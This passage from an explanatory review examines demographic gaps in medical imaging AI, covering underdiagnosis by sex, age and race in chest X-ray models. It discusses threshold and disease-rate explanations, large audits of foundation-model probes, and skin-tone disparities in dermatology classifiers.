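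The groups with the most missed disease were not always those with the fewest images. Women and Black patients had high rates of missed disease, yet in MIMIC-CXR women supplied 48% of the images, and Black patients supplied 19% of those with a recorded race, second only to White patients. Asian patients supplied 3% and were not among the groups with high rates. Missed disease matched small group size more closely for age. The most underdiagnosed age group was also the smallest in MIMIC-CXR, the NIH archive and the combined data, with 1% to 2.4% of the images. In CheXpert, however, patients aged 20 to 40 were the most underdiagnosed, although they supplied 13% of the images and those under 20 supplied less than 1%. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues also found that the smallest intersectional groups did not consistently do worst.

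### The dispute over disease rates and labels

Groups with higher rates of missed disease usually had lower rates of false alarms. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues argue that this rules out random error, which would raise both rates, and that the networks were selectively labeling these patients healthy. They say the networks may be amplifying human bias, since doctors also underdiagnose women, Black patients and poor patients for some conditions.

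In a 2022 letter to *Nature Medicine*, Bernhardt and colleagues argued that the study could not identify the cause of the gaps, and that gaps are likely whenever a single threshold is used for groups with different disease rates, according to a news article in *Diagnosis* (Lee, 2022). For example, suppose an X-ray shows an ambiguous shadow that is equally common in sick and healthy people. If the model can infer the patient's age from the image, a well-calibrated score for "no finding" is the proportion of that age group with no finding, which in MIMIC-CXR is 0.63 for patients aged 18 to 40 and 0.23 for those over 80. With a threshold of 0.5, the model classifies the younger patients with such shadows as healthy and the older ones as sick. It therefore misses every sick patient in the younger group and raises a false alarm for every healthy patient in the older group, although its scores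 are correct as probabilities.

Another result in the original study fits this account. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues calculated what share of the patients the networks labelled healthy were actually sick. This share was lower for women than for men and lower for younger patients than for older ones, the reverse of the main result. The table shows how this can happen, using 1,000 images from each age group, disease rates from MIMIC-CXR and invented error rates.

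| | Aged 18–40 | Over 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Sick patients | 370 | 770 |
| Sick patients called healthy | 111 | 77 |
| Healthy patients called healthy | 567 of 630 | 138 of 230 |
| Share of sick patients called healthy | 30% | 10% |
| Share of patients called healthy who are sick | 16% | 36% |

The model is three times as likely to call a sick patient healthy if the patient is young rather than old. But when it calls a patient healthy, it is wrong more than twice as often for old patients as for young ones.

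The original researchers accepted much of the criticism in their reply, Lee reports, including the points on disease rates, biased training data and the use of software to assign the "no finding" label. They maintained that developers must address biases in the datasets before hospitals use such models. Their original paper had argued that missing disease more often in one group is harmful even when the disease is rarer there. This is a reasonable argument about harm, but it does not establish what causes the gap. Mukherjee, Shen and Liu (2022) raised a related point in a second letter, *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias*. Age is one possible confounder, because if Black patients in the archive are younger on average, age may explain part of the racial gap.

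The labels also make it hard to test whether the networks amplified the doctors' bias, because the measured underdiagnosis rate excludes patients whose disease the doctors missed.

### CheXzero and three radiologists

CheXzero learned from radiologists' reports instead of disease labels, so errors by labelling software could not affect its training, but findings the radiologists missed still could. Yang and colleagues tested it for underdiagnosis on five public archives. Doctors had labelled the test images by hand in three of them: 666 images from CheXpert, 5,323 from VinDr-CXR and 39,053 from PadChest. Software had labelled the images from MIMIC-CXR and the NIH archive.

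Yang and colleagues compared CheXzero with three board-certified radiologists on the 666 CheXpert images. Overall, the model matched or outperformed them, with an AUROC of 0.92 for an enlarged cardiomediastinum (a widening of the heart and the central part of the chest), 0.94 for pleural effusion and 0.92 for lung opacity. But for all three findings, its rate of missed disease differed more between groups than the radiologists' average did. The difference was greatest when they compared White men with Black women. For an enlarged cardiomediastinum, they report *p*-values of about 10⁻¹³¹ for sex, 10⁻¹⁰³ for age, 10⁻⁹³ for race and 10⁻²⁰⁶ for race and sex combined.

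These *p*-values greatly overstate the strength of the evidence. If the test set has the same mix of patients as the whole CheXpert archive, about 36 of its 666 images are of Black patients, including about 15 of Black women. Only images of patients with the disease count towards the rate of missed disease. If a third of the Black women had an enlarged cardiomediastinum, their rate would depend on five images, and one more missed case would raise it by 20 percentage points.

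The tiny *p*-values probably come from bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing random samples from the same images, with replacement, and recalculating the gap each time. Yang and colleagues drew 1,000 samples, which would give 1,000 gaps for the model and 1,000 for the radiologists. The paper doesn't specify which values the significance test compared. But the White men and Black women together would account for only about 240 images, and the rank-sum test they used cannot produce a *p*-value below about 10⁻¹⁴⁰ from two sets of 240 values. They therefore probably got 10⁻²⁰⁶ by comparing the two lists of bootstrap results. If so, drawing 10,000 samples from the same patients would have made the *p*-values even smaller.

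The comparison by sex and age is better supported, because these groups are larger and Yang and colleagues also compared CheXzero with radiologists on VinDr-CXR. That archive doesn't record race, so the claim that CheXzero shows a larger disparity for Black women than radiologists do depends on the small CheXpert sample.

### Missed disease in MIMIC-CXR and PadChest

Yang and colleagues used 357,167 images from MIMIC-CXR, so small samples are not a problem here. CheXzero misclassified sick patients as healthy more often if they were women, Black or aged 18 to 40, and the rate was substantially higher for combinations such as Black women. This rate, the false positive rate for "no finding", differed by around 20 percentage points between women aged 18 to 40 (25,350 images) and women over 80 (29,209 images). As in the conventional networks, groups with more missed disease had fewer false alarms,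 so the objection about disease rates applies here too.

CheXzero had trained on this archive, but Yang and colleagues found the same pattern in CheXpert, the NIH archive and VinDr-CXR. Their NIH result differs from that of Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues, whose networks missed more disease in men and in patients over 80. Yang and colleagues had 1,019 NIH images of patients over 80, far more than the earlier test set had, and CheXzero had not trained on NIH patients. The earlier study's opposite result may therefore have come from its small sample or from training on the NIH hospital's unusual patients.

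A gap in "no finding" can also arise because the groups have different diseases. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found that the patients their networks missed were more likely than other sick patients to have a lung lesion and less likely to have a pleural effusion. If young adults tend to have diseases that are harder to see, a model will miss disease in them more often, even when it detects each disease equally well at every age. Yang and colleagues found similar gaps when they looked at lung opacity and pneumonia separately, so the mix of diseases probably doesn't fully explain them. But the severity of a single disease can also vary with age, and a label such as "pneumonia" doesn't record severity.

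Yang and colleagues compared the share of cases CheXzero missed in different demographic groups for each of 48 findings in PadChest. They chose findings that appeared in more than 100 of the hand-labelled images and that CheXzero could detect with an AUROC of at least 0.7. The share of missed cases differed between men and women by more than 5 percentage points for 31 of the 48, and the largest difference was 24.1 points, for multiple nodules. Between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80, the difference exceeded 20 points for 45 findings and reached 100 points for tracheostomy tubes (breathing tubes placed through the neck).

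The evidence for the sex gaps is weaker than it looks. Only 102 images showed multiple nodules. If half were of women and the model missed about half of the cases, the gap between the sexes would have a margin of error of about plus or minus 19 points. The published interval, from 22.5 to 26.0 points, is far too narrow for so few images. Even if a model missed disease equally often in men and women, a finding with about 100 images would show a gap of more than 5 points in either direction about 60% of the time. Many of the 48 findings probably have far more images, so chance is unlikely to explain all 31 gaps, but the count alone is poor evidence of how widespread the problem is.

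The age gaps are harder to attribute to chance. If a finding's 100 images matched PadChest's overall age proportions, about 9 would come from young adults and 23 from patients over 80. If CheXzero missed cases at the same rate in both groups, a gap above 20 points would appear by chance roughly 30% of the time, and less often for more common findings. Yang and colleagues found such gaps for 94% of the findings. For tracheostomy tubes, the gap was 100 points because CheXzero detected every tube in one age group and none in the other, but PadChest's proportions imply only about 14 images from young adults.

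### Can CheXzero recognise a patient's group?

CheXzero may use signs of age, sex or race when it diagnoses disease. To test whether it could, Yang and colleagues selected 480 MIMIC-CXR images with equal numbers from each sex, age band and racial group, then trained a simple classifier on CheXzero's unchanged features to predict each attribute.

| Group to recognise | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Women | 0.92 |
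| Aged 18–40 | 0.94 |
| Black patients | 0.78 |
| Black women | 0.83 |

Three radiologists with more than ten years of experience in chest imaging tried to identify the same attributes. They recognised sex fairly well, did much worse on age and were barely better than chance on race. The comparison favours the model, because its classifier had training examples for this task and the radiologists had none. When Yang and colleagues instead prompted CheXzero directly, with sentences such as "The patient's gender is female", its predictions were less accurate but mostly still better than chance.

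Yang and colleagues suggest that this demographic information might drive the underdiagnosis, but the experiment does not establish that CheXzero uses it in diagnosis. In a more direct test, they added the patient's group to the diagnostic sentences, as in "The female patient has pneumonia". The gaps narrowed for lung opacity and "no finding" but not for pneumonia. The wording of the sentences can therefore change the gaps, but this is not evidence of what the model does when the sentences don't mention a group.

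### Are the gaps wider in foundation models?

Yang and colleagues also compared CheXzero with a conventional DenseNet that was about as accurate overall. On MIMIC-CXR test images that neither model had trained on, CheXzero had smaller gaps for every attribute and task. On the other four archives, the DenseNet generally had smaller gaps. Testing on a single archive can therefore be misleading about whether foundation models have smaller gaps than older models.

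In a 2025 conference abstract, *Foundation Models Fail to Close Fairness Gaps in Medical AI*, Khosravi, Khosravi and colleagues compared a conventional network with classifiers trained on the features of RAD-DINO and of Google's CXR Foundation model. They found little difference on 243,331 frontal images from MIMIC-CXR. They trained each model twice, once with labels from the CheXpert software and once with labels that a language model had extracted from the same reports. The table gives the difference between Black and White patients in the false positive rate for "no finding", in percentage points.

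| | CheXpert software labels | Language model labels |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional network | 7.1 | 5.4 |
| RAD-DINO | 8.5 | 6.8 |
| Google's CXR Foundation | 6.6 | 5.4 |

With the CheXpert labels, the 95% confidence interval for the conventional network's racial gap ran from 5.5 to 8.8 points, which includes the figures for both foundation models. The gaps between men and women were much smaller, at 1.5 to 2.0 points. Pre-training on large collections of X-rays neither removed the racial gap nor made it clearly worse.

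The new labels reduced the racial gap by about a fifth, the sex gap by an average of 26% and the age gap by 35% to 46%. This is the most direct evidence so far that the labelling software contributes to the gaps, and it partly supports the criticism of Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues' labels. It also suggests that the software affects the racial gap more than audits of its errors had indicated. The size of the effect is uncertain because, if Khosravi and colleagues also used the new labels to test the models, some of the improvement may come from a more accurate test rather than better diagnoses.

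A larger comparison suggests that age is the main source of unequal errors. In *Demographic Bias in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, another 2025 abstract, Chavoshi, Li and colleagues used 1,304,022 chest X-rays to test RAD-DINO, CheXagent and a Google model. They classified images as normal or abnormal in two ways. The simpler method compared each image's features with typical features of normal and abnormal X-rays, calculated from a demographically balanced set. The other trained XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, on the features.

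XGBoost was much more accurate, raising the AUROC on frontal images from 0.83 to 0.95 for RAD-DINO, from 0.87 to 0.97 for CheXagent and from 0.87 to 0.96 for the Google model. But gaps between groups remained, and the largest were between age groups with both methods. The rate of missed disease differed by up to 27.8 percentage points between the best and worst age groups, and the rate of false alarms by up to 29.8. The age gaps were especially wide with XGBoost, even though it was more accurate overall. Balancing the reference images did not remove the age gaps either, but this did not change what the encoders had learned in pre-training.

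CheXagent had the highest AUROC and the smallest average gaps, at 6.7 points for both missed disease and false alarms. The Google model had the largest average gap in missed disease (8.4 points), and RAD-DINO had the largest in false alarms (9.6 points). *Fairness and robustness of CLIP-based models for chest X-rays*, which covers models trained on images and text, also reports gaps between age groups but more equal results by sex and race.

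### Age gaps in CT scans

The age pattern also appears in CT scans. *Benchmarking Multimodal Clinical Foundation Models to Reveal Significant Demographic Disparities* (2026) compares three foundation models, MedImageInsight, MedSigLIP and BiomedCLIP, on scans of the blood vessels in the lungs. Simple classifiers used the models' unchanged features to detect pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lungs) and to predict seven later outcomes, such as hospital readmission. The classifiers missed 63% to 80% of positive cases among patients aged 18 to 40, and 31% to 41% among those aged 75 to 90. The age gap was larger than the race and sex gaps in all eight tasks. Adding the patients' health records to the scans hardly improved accuracy.

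Seven of the eight tasks are forecasts, so a "missed" case in those tasks is usually a patient whose later outcome the model failed to predict, not a disease it overlooked in the scan. Outcomes such as readmission are probably also more common in older patients. If so, the classifiers could have learned to give younger patients lower scores, as in the example of the ambiguous shadow.

*MedImageInsight* (2024), the developers' own paper on one of these models, had reported much more equal results. The average AUROC on a partner hospital's images was only 0.3 points higher for women than for men, and it varied little with age. The other study used different images and tasks, which may explain some of the contrast. It also measured the share of missed cases rather than AUROC.

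The benchmark's attempt to correct the age gap suggests that the threshold contributes to it. In adversarial debiasing, a second network is trained to predict the patient's age from the features that the classifier uses, and the classifier is penalised when the prediction is accurate. For MedImageInsight, this reduced the age gap in missed cases from 33.3 to 6.9 percentage points, while AUROC fell by only 0.011. It is more likely that signs of youth had been lowering young patients' scores, leaving many who were sick below the threshold, than that the model could not recognise their disease. If it could not, removing information about age would probably not have helped them so much. The method did not work reliably for BiomedCLIP.

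## One decision threshold for groups with different scores

A model can miss more disease in one group without being worse at distinguishing that group's sick patients from its healthy ones. This happens when something in the images, such as signs of youth, lowers everyone's scores in that group.

Suppose a model's scores follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1. In group A, healthy patients have a mean score of 0 and sick patients a mean of 2. The difference between the scores of a random sick patient and a random healthy one has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, so the AUROC is Φ(2/√2) = 0.92, where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. In group B, every score is 0.5 lower. The developer uses a threshold of 1.16 for both groups, which detects 80% of the sick patients in group A.

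| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score, healthy / sick | 0 / 2 | −0.5 / 1.5 |
| AUROC | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Sensitivity at 1.16 | 80% | 63% |
| False positive rate (FPR) at 1.16 | 12% | 5% |

The AUROC is the same in both groups because lowering every score in group B by the same amount doesn't change the order of the scores. But with one threshold for both groups, the model misses 37 of every 100 sick patients in group B, compared with 20 in group A. A threshold of 0.66 for group B would give both groups the same error rates.

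Real gaps between groups can combine a shift in scores with poorer separation of sick from healthy patients. *Deep Learning Estimation of Forced Expiratory Volume in One Second/Forced Vital Capacity* describes a model that detects obstructive lung disease from chest X-rays. Its sensitivity was 75% for White patients and 43% for Asian patients, whose ethnicity the researchers inferred from surnames. The false positive rate was also lower for Asian patients (19% versus 33%), as expected if their scores were shifted downward. But if scores were normally distributed with equal spread, a shift that lowered the false positive rate this much would lower sensitivity only to about 59%. The model was therefore probably also worse at separating sick from healthy patients in the Asian group.

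A shift can do harm even if a hospital never sets a threshold. If software sorts X-rays so that doctors read the highest scores first, the shift puts more of the healthy patients from group A ahead of sick patients from group B. Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, measured this with a cross-group AUROC, the probability that a random sick patient from one group scores above a random healthy patient from the other. In the example, it is 0.96 for the sick in group A and 0.86 for the sick in group B. Kallus and Zhou also calculated it for a simple model of heart disease risk that had an AUROC of 0.768 in both men and women. The cross-group AUROC was 0.795 for men with the disease and 0.737 for women.

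### How unequal disease rates shift the scores

One possible cause of a shift is that the disease is more common in one group's training images. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds of disease for a patient with image *x* from group *g* are

ln odds(sick | *x*, *g*) = ln [*p*(*x* | sick, *g*) / *p*(*x* | healthy, *g*)] + ln [*r* / (1 − *r*)]

The first term measures how much more typical the image is of the group's sick patients than of its healthy ones. The second depends only on *r*, the disease rate in the group. If the rate is 20% in group A and 10% in group B, the second term is ln(0.20/0.80) = −1.39 for A and ln(0.10/0.90) = −2.20 for B. Two patients with equally suspicious images, one from each group, therefore get log-odds that differ by 0.81.

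In the example with normally distributed scores, one standard deviation corresponds to 2 units of log-odds, so a shift of 0.81 is about 0.4 standard deviations. A threshold that detects 80% of the sick patients in group A would detect about 67% in group B, and the FPR would be 12% in group A and 6% in group B.

The formula has no term for the number of images from each group. A training set with the same number of images from A and B would produce the same shift if the disease were still twice as common in A.

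The model can add the group's disease rate to the score only if it can recognise the group. In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025), Pfohl, Harris and colleagues consider groups with different disease rates, where sick patients look the same in both groups and so do healthy ones. They show that any model without information about the group has equal error rates in both, while the best possible model with that information generally does not. Gichoya and colleagues found that a network can identify race from chest X-rays, so X-ray models are closer to the case where the model has information about the group.

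Pfohl and colleagues stress that such differences remain even with unlimited, representative data. In their simulations, adding group membership to a model's inputs improved its predictions overall wherever it was informative. But sensitivity and specificity (one minus the FPR) did not both improve, and often one rose while the other fell.

*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018), which mainly discusses pretrial detention, defends a single threshold for groups with different scores. If the scores are accurate risks and errors are equally harmful for everybody, a single threshold holds people at the same risk to the same standard. The groups' error rates still differ because they also depend on how many people in each group have risks far above or below the threshold. On this view, unequal error rates are not evidence that a model is unfair.

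The argument depends on the scores being accurate. A group's recorded disease rate may be lower only because doctors overlooked the disease. The rates may also be different at the hospital that uses the model. If 20% of both groups are sick there, the log-odds for group B are 0.81 too low, and the model misses extra cases in that group that the group's actual risk doesn't justify.

### Shifts in two hospitals

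*Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) reports shifts in the direction the formula predicts. The researchers trained conventional DenseNet-121 networks on MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert and set each threshold to give an overall FPR of 20%. The table shows their results for pleural effusion.

| | MIMIC-CXR: White | MIMIC-CXR: Black | CheXpert: White | CheXpert: Black |
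|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of images | 77% | 19% | 78% | 7% |
| Disease rate | 27% | 16% | 41% | 33% |
| AUROC | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Sensitivity | 84% | 79% | 77% | 71% |
| FPR | 22% | 15% | 21% | 16% |

In both hospitals, effusion was less common in Black patients, and the network classified their images as positive less often whether or not they had it. The pattern was reversed for "no finding", which was more common among Black patients in MIMIC-CXR (38%, compared with 29% among White patients). Among patients with disease, the network wrongly gave this label to 25% of Black patients and 19% of White patients.

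The size of the shift fits the formula less well. The two groups' effusion rates differ by about 0.66 in log-odds in MIMIC-CXR and 0.34 in CheXpert, so a network trained on MIMIC-CXR should produce the larger shift. Glocker and colleagues tested each network on the other hospital's images and found that the shifts stayed about the same. On MIMIC-CXR images, the network trained on CheXpert had a sensitivity gap of 7 points, compared with 5 points for the network trained on MIMIC-CXR. They suggest that the make-up of the test set may cause the shifts. But both training sets had lower effusion rates in Black patients, so the experiment does not rule out some effect of the training data.

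Black patients in the test sets were on average 2 to 5 years younger than White and Asian patients in MIMIC-CXR, and 5 to 8 years younger in CheXpert. When Glocker and colleagues resampled the test images to even out race, age and disease rates, the shift for "no finding" disappeared in CheXpert and nearly disappeared in MIMIC-CXR. For effusion, Black patients still had a lower sensitivity and false positive rate in both archives.

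The mix of other diseases in a group can also shift its scores. A patient without pneumonia may have fluid around the lungs, which can raise the pneumonia score. If such patients are rarer in one group, that group will have fewer false alarms for pneumonia.

### X-ray view

How staff take the X-ray can also make scores differ between groups. Patients who can stand usually face the detector, so the beam passes from back to front. For patients too ill to stand, staff often bring a portable machine to the bed and take the image from front to back. *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* reports that 60.5% of the frontal images in MIMIC-CXR, which includes many intensive-care and emergency patients, are portable images of this kind. A model can learn to treat the portable view as a sign of illness. A group with fewer portable images would then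 get lower scores.

Lotter (2024) studied this problem in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* and tried a separate threshold for each view. The table gives the resulting gaps between racial groups in MIMIC-CXR, in percentage points, as listed by Lotfinia and colleagues for a label that covers any abnormal finding.

| Training data | Sensitivity gap, one threshold | Sensitivity gap, threshold per view | FPR gap, one threshold | FPR gap, threshold per view |
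|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | 7.7 | 4.2 | 9.2 | 7.9 |
| CheXpert | 7.5 | 5.4 | 10.9 | 10.5 |

Setting a separate threshold for each imaging view reduced the sensitivity gap by 45% in one model and 28% in the other, without using the patient's race. It changed the gap in false alarms much less. The view therefore seems to explain part of the difference in how often disease is missed, but not most of the difference between the groups' scores.

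### Race gaps in 117 chest models

The studies by Glocker and colleagues and by Lotter each covered only a few models. Lotfinia and colleagues compared groups in 133 models built on 13 public encoders, including RAD-DINO and BiomedCLIP. Of these, 117 were for chest X-rays, with one linear probe for each of 13 findings on each of nine encoders. They set one threshold per model that gave 80% sensitivity on validation images, and compared racial groups within each of the two hospitals that record race.

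They measured the gap as the difference between the highest and lowest group values, which is above zero even when the groups differ only by chance. They resampled patients to estimate the difference expected by chance.

| Race gaps | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|
| Models with a significant AUROC gap | 0 of 117 | 0 of 117 |
| Median AUROC gap (expected by chance) | 0.060 (0.046) | 0.034 (0.033) |
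| Models with a significant sensitivity gap | 0 of 117 | 0 of 117 |
| Models with a significant FPR gap | 107 of 117 | 54 of 117 |
| Median FPR gap (expected by chance) | 0.118 (0.038) | 0.059 (0.029) |

For every 100 images without the finding, the median model on MIMIC-CXR gave 12 more false alarms for one racial group than for another. If such gaps come from shifts in scores between groups, the group with the fewest false alarms should also tend to have the most missed cases. This was true in 60 of the 117 models on MIMIC-CXR, about twice the 29 expected by chance, so the gaps were not simply worse performance for the groups with more false alarms. The evidence was weaker on CheXpert, where it was true in 48 models and 39 were expected by chance.

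Among MIMIC-CXR patients under 40, the models had a median sensitivity of 70% and a median FPR of 28% for White patients, compared with 50% and 13% for Hispanic patients. If the scores are normally distributed with equal spread, both pairs of rates correspond to an AUROC of about 0.78 or 0.79. The difference between the groups is then almost exactly what a single threshold would produce if Hispanic patients' scores were half a standard deviation lower. However, medians over many models are only a rough guide to any one model.

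The pattern was clearer between men and women. The sex with fewer false alarms also had more missed cases in 102 of the 117 models in MIMIC-CXR and 87 in CheXpert, compared with about 59 expected by chance. Sex gaps in AUROC were significant only in PadChest, in 8 of 54 models. Seven of those eight models detected an enlarged heart, and all seven performed better in women.

Age and view did not fully explain the racial gaps in false alarms. When Lotfinia and colleagues compared patients within the same hospital, the average FPR gap was significant in 114 of the 117 models. When they compared patients with the same view and age band, it was still significant in 88. Smaller groups also make a real gap harder to detect, so the drop to 88 does not show how much age and view contribute.

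Pooling all the chest archives gives a different AUROC result, with a significant race gap in 40 models. All the Hispanic test patients came from MIMIC-CXR and most of the Asian ones from CheXpert, so some of this gap may be a difference between hospitals.

### Race-balanced and random encoders

Lotfinia and colleagues then pre-trained 22 encoders of their own, starting from general image models. They trained some on 180,300 MIMIC-CXR images, with racial categories in their natural proportions, and others on a subset with 5,576 images from each of five racial categories, one of them "other". They again trained a linear probe for each finding. They also included an untrained encoder with random weights.

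| Encoder | Models with a significant race gap in FPR | Median gap |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained on natural proportions | 146 of 156 | 0.089 |
| Pre-trained on race-balanced data | 75 of 78 | 0.096 |
| Random weights | 13 of 13 | 0.093 |

These figures are averages of the gaps within the two hospitals. None of these models had a significant race gap in AUROC in either hospital. In direct comparisons between natural and balanced pre-training, the FPR gap changed significantly in only 15 of 78 pairs, growing in 7 and shrinking in 8.

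Pre-training cannot have caused the gap in the models with random weights. Their encoders still pass on some information about race, since Glocker and colleagues predicted race from a random network's features with an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.75. A probe trained on disease labels could use this information.

The experiment did not test balanced labelled data, because every probe was trained on labelled images in their natural proportions, regardless of the images used to train its encoder. Balancing the number of images from each race leaves each race's disease rate unchanged, so it should not remove a shift caused by those rates. The results fit the base-rate explanation, but they would also fit a shift caused by the test patients' ages or other diseases.

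The pre-training task mattered more than the racial balance. In 51 of the 54 comparisons where the FPR gap differed significantly between image-report matching and another task, the gap was smaller with matching. Matching also gave a higher overall AUROC, by a median of more than 0.04. A more accurate model produces fewer false alarms at a sensitivity of 80%, which may be why the gap between groups was smaller.

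### What the absence of an AUROC gap can establish

A gap that is not statistically significant may still be real. In MIMIC-CXR, the median race gap in AUROC was 0.060, but it would have had to exceed about 0.082 to be significant in a single test, and a higher value after correction for the number of models. To check how easily they could detect a loss of accuracy, Lotfinia and colleagues added random noise to one group's scores. When the noise produced a median AUROC gap of 0.042, they detected the loss only 25% of the time.

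Sample size also partly explains the contrast between AUROC and FPR. Most findings are absent from most images, so FPR is usually calculated from many more images than sensitivity is. AUROC needs enough images both with and without the finding. A real gap is therefore easier to detect in FPR, and the lack of significant race gaps in sensitivity is not evidence that the models missed disease equally often. The gap sizes in MIMIC-CXR are better evidence for a shift, because the median FPR gap was three times the value expected by chance and the AUROC gap was only 1.3 times.

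The results from the 117 models are also not independent, because the models share test patients and many share an encoder. All 117 are linear probes, so fine-tuned models could behave differently.

### Too few images or unequal disease rates

If a small group supplies too few images for a model to learn what disease looks like in its patients, the model's AUROC for that group should be lower, and more images from the group should raise it. Racial groups within a hospital show little sign of this. In Glocker and colleagues' MIMIC-CXR data, Asian patients supplied only 4% of the images, but their AUROC was 0.90 for effusion and 0.86 for "no finding", slightly higher than for White patients. A small loss is still possible, since the AUROC for effusion in CheXpert after resampling was 0.85 in Black patients, compared with 0.87 in White patients.

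If unequal disease rates cause the gap, imbalanced training data are still responsible in the broad sense, but adding more images with the same disease rates will not correct it. Setting a different threshold for each group could, but whether hospitals should do so is a separate question.

A shortage of images is a more plausible explanation for age gaps. Within hospitals, Lotfinia and colleagues found significant age gaps in AUROC in 64 of the 117 chest models and in FPR in 116. They also found AUROC gaps between patients with different types of health insurance in 59 models, but none remained significant when they compared patients of similar age. Even for age, a lower AUROC may only mean that disease is harder to see in some patients.

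## Gaps by skin tone and race in skin and tissue models

A shortage of training images is a more natural explanation for unequal accuracy in skin models than for racial gaps in chest X-ray models. Many diseases look different on different skin tones. Redness, for example, is harder to see on dark skin, so doctors often underestimate how severe inflammation is. A model trained mostly on images of light skin may have too few examples of dark skin to learn these differences.

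The most widely used public collections, HAM10000 and ISIC, contain few images of dark skin, according to the review *Artificial intelligence vs. dermoscopy for malignancy risk stratification of pigmented skin lesions*. Exact shares are hard to give because many collections don't record skin type. *Towards Realization of Augmented Intelligence in Dermatology* (2021) describes a diagnostic system whose validation data had under 3% of cases with Fitzpatrick type V skin and one case of type VI, the darkest. Newer collections have started to fill the gap. *A Global Atlas of Digital Dermatology to Map Innovation and Disparities* (2026) cites PASSION, with images from sub-Saharan Africa, and DermaCon-IN, with images from India.

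### Three networks and three dermatologists

In *Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set*, Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022) tested whether existing networks could tell malignant from benign lesions on dark skin. They assembled the Diverse Dermatology Images (DDI) set, 656 photographs of lesions that Stanford clinics biopsied between 2010 and 2020. No earlier public benchmark had biopsy-confirmed cancers on dark skin.

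For each lesion on dark skin (types V–VI), they looked for a lesion on light skin (types I–II) with the same diagnosis, from a patient of the same sex and similar age. This gave 207 images of dark skin, including 48 of cancers, and 208 of light skin, including 49 of cancers. The other 241 images, of types III–IV, were unmatched.

None of the three networks was a foundation model. ModelDerm was available online, and its developers had trained it on images of White and Asian patients. Daneshjou and colleagues trained the other two themselves, mostly on images of White patients. They used five image collections for DeepDerm, and only the dermoscopic images in the dataset of the same name for HAM 10000. Three dermatologists also judged the DDI photographs. Each cell in the table gives the result for light skin, then dark skin.

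| | AUROC, all lesions | AUROC, common diseases only | Sensitivity, all lesions | False positive rate, all lesions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 0.64 / 0.55 | 0.68 / 0.70 | 41% / 12% | 25% / 11% |
| DeepDerm | 0.61 / 0.50 | 0.64 / 0.55 | 69% / 23% | 62% / 32% |
| HAM 10000 | 0.72 / 0.57 | 0.75 / 0.62 | 2% / 6% | 1% / 1% |
| Dermatologists | 0.75 / 0.62 | 0.80 / 0.81 | 84% / 40% | 40% / 21% |

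All three networks had a lower AUROC on dark skin than on light skin, by 9 to 15 points. But even on light skin, their AUROCs on the DDI photographs were 20 to 30 points below the 0.88 to 0.94 they had reached on their original test sets. This drop is partly because doctors rarely biopsy a lesion that is obviously harmless, so the benign lesions in DDI are unusually hard to tell from cancers.

The sensitivity gaps were much larger. ModelDerm detected about 20 of the 49 cancers on light skin and 6 of the 48 on dark skin, while DeepDerm detected about 34 and 11, respectively. Both differences are very unlikely to be due to chance. HAM 10000 missed nearly every cancer in both groups because the threshold that suited its original test images was far too high for these photographs.

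ModelDerm and DeepDerm also had fewer false positives on dark skin, which would happen if they gave both benign and malignant lesions lower scores there. If the scores follow normal distributions with equal spread, a shift that explains the drop in false positives would account for about two-thirds of the lost sensitivity in each network. A lower threshold for dark skin could recover only that share, because the networks were also worse at separating cancers from benign lesions. On dark skin, DeepDerm classified 23% of cancers and 32% of benign lesions as malignant.

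The matched groups also differed greatly in their mix of diseases. When Daneshjou and colleagues could not find the same diagnosis on light skin, they accepted a similar one. As a result, 42 of the 49 cancers on light skin were common types, but only 16 of the 48 on dark skin were. The rest were rare cancers, such as cutaneous metastases and lymphomas of the skin, which appeared seldom or never in the networks' training data.

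The AUROC gap disappeared for ModelDerm and the dermatologists when only common diseases were included, but not for DeepDerm and HAM 10000. These figures are imprecise because they depend on 16 cancers on dark skin. The mix of cancers explains only part of the sensitivity gaps. If common types had made up the same share of cancers in both groups, and detection rates for common and uncommon types had stayed the same, these gaps would have shrunk by about a third for ModelDerm and a seventh for DeepDerm.

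The dermatologists' results suggest that label bias could contribute too. They detected 84% of the cancers on light skin and 40% of those on dark skin. (These figures come from the paper's supplement. The main text gives 72% and 59%, but the *p*-value printed beside them fits the larger difference.) Many skin datasets use labels that dermatologists assigned from photographs, and those labels may miss cancers on dark skin just as often.

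### Fine-tuning on diverse images

Daneshjou and colleagues then fine-tuned DeepDerm and HAM 10000 on 60% of the DDI images and tested them on 20%, across 20 random splits. DeepDerm's AUROC rose to 0.72 on light skin and 0.74 on dark skin, and HAM 10000's rose to 0.74 and 0.77. This closed the gap, and both networks now outperformed the dermatologists on dark skin.

This shows that changing the training data can remove a gap, but not that the number of dark-skin images was responsible. The new images also included uncommon cancers, which were concentrated on dark skin, and ordinary photographs, which HAM 10000 had never trained on. A useful control would be to fine-tune the networks on the light-skin images alone. If the gap still closed, examples of dark skin would not have been necessary to close it. The test sets were also small, with about ten cancers on dark skin in each.

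Daneshjou and colleagues also tried three training methods meant to even out accuracy across groups of training images, and none narrowed DeepDerm's gap. They took this as evidence that the training data lacked diverse images. But their earlier paper, *Disparities in Dermatology AI* (2021), explains that they had no skin types for the training images and grouped them by source collection instead. The methods could not have favoured dark skin if every collection contained very little of it. *Disparities in Dermatology AI* also reports that DeepDerm had trained on images from the sites that supplied the DDI set, so unfamiliar clinics probably did not cause its gap.

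### Current skin models

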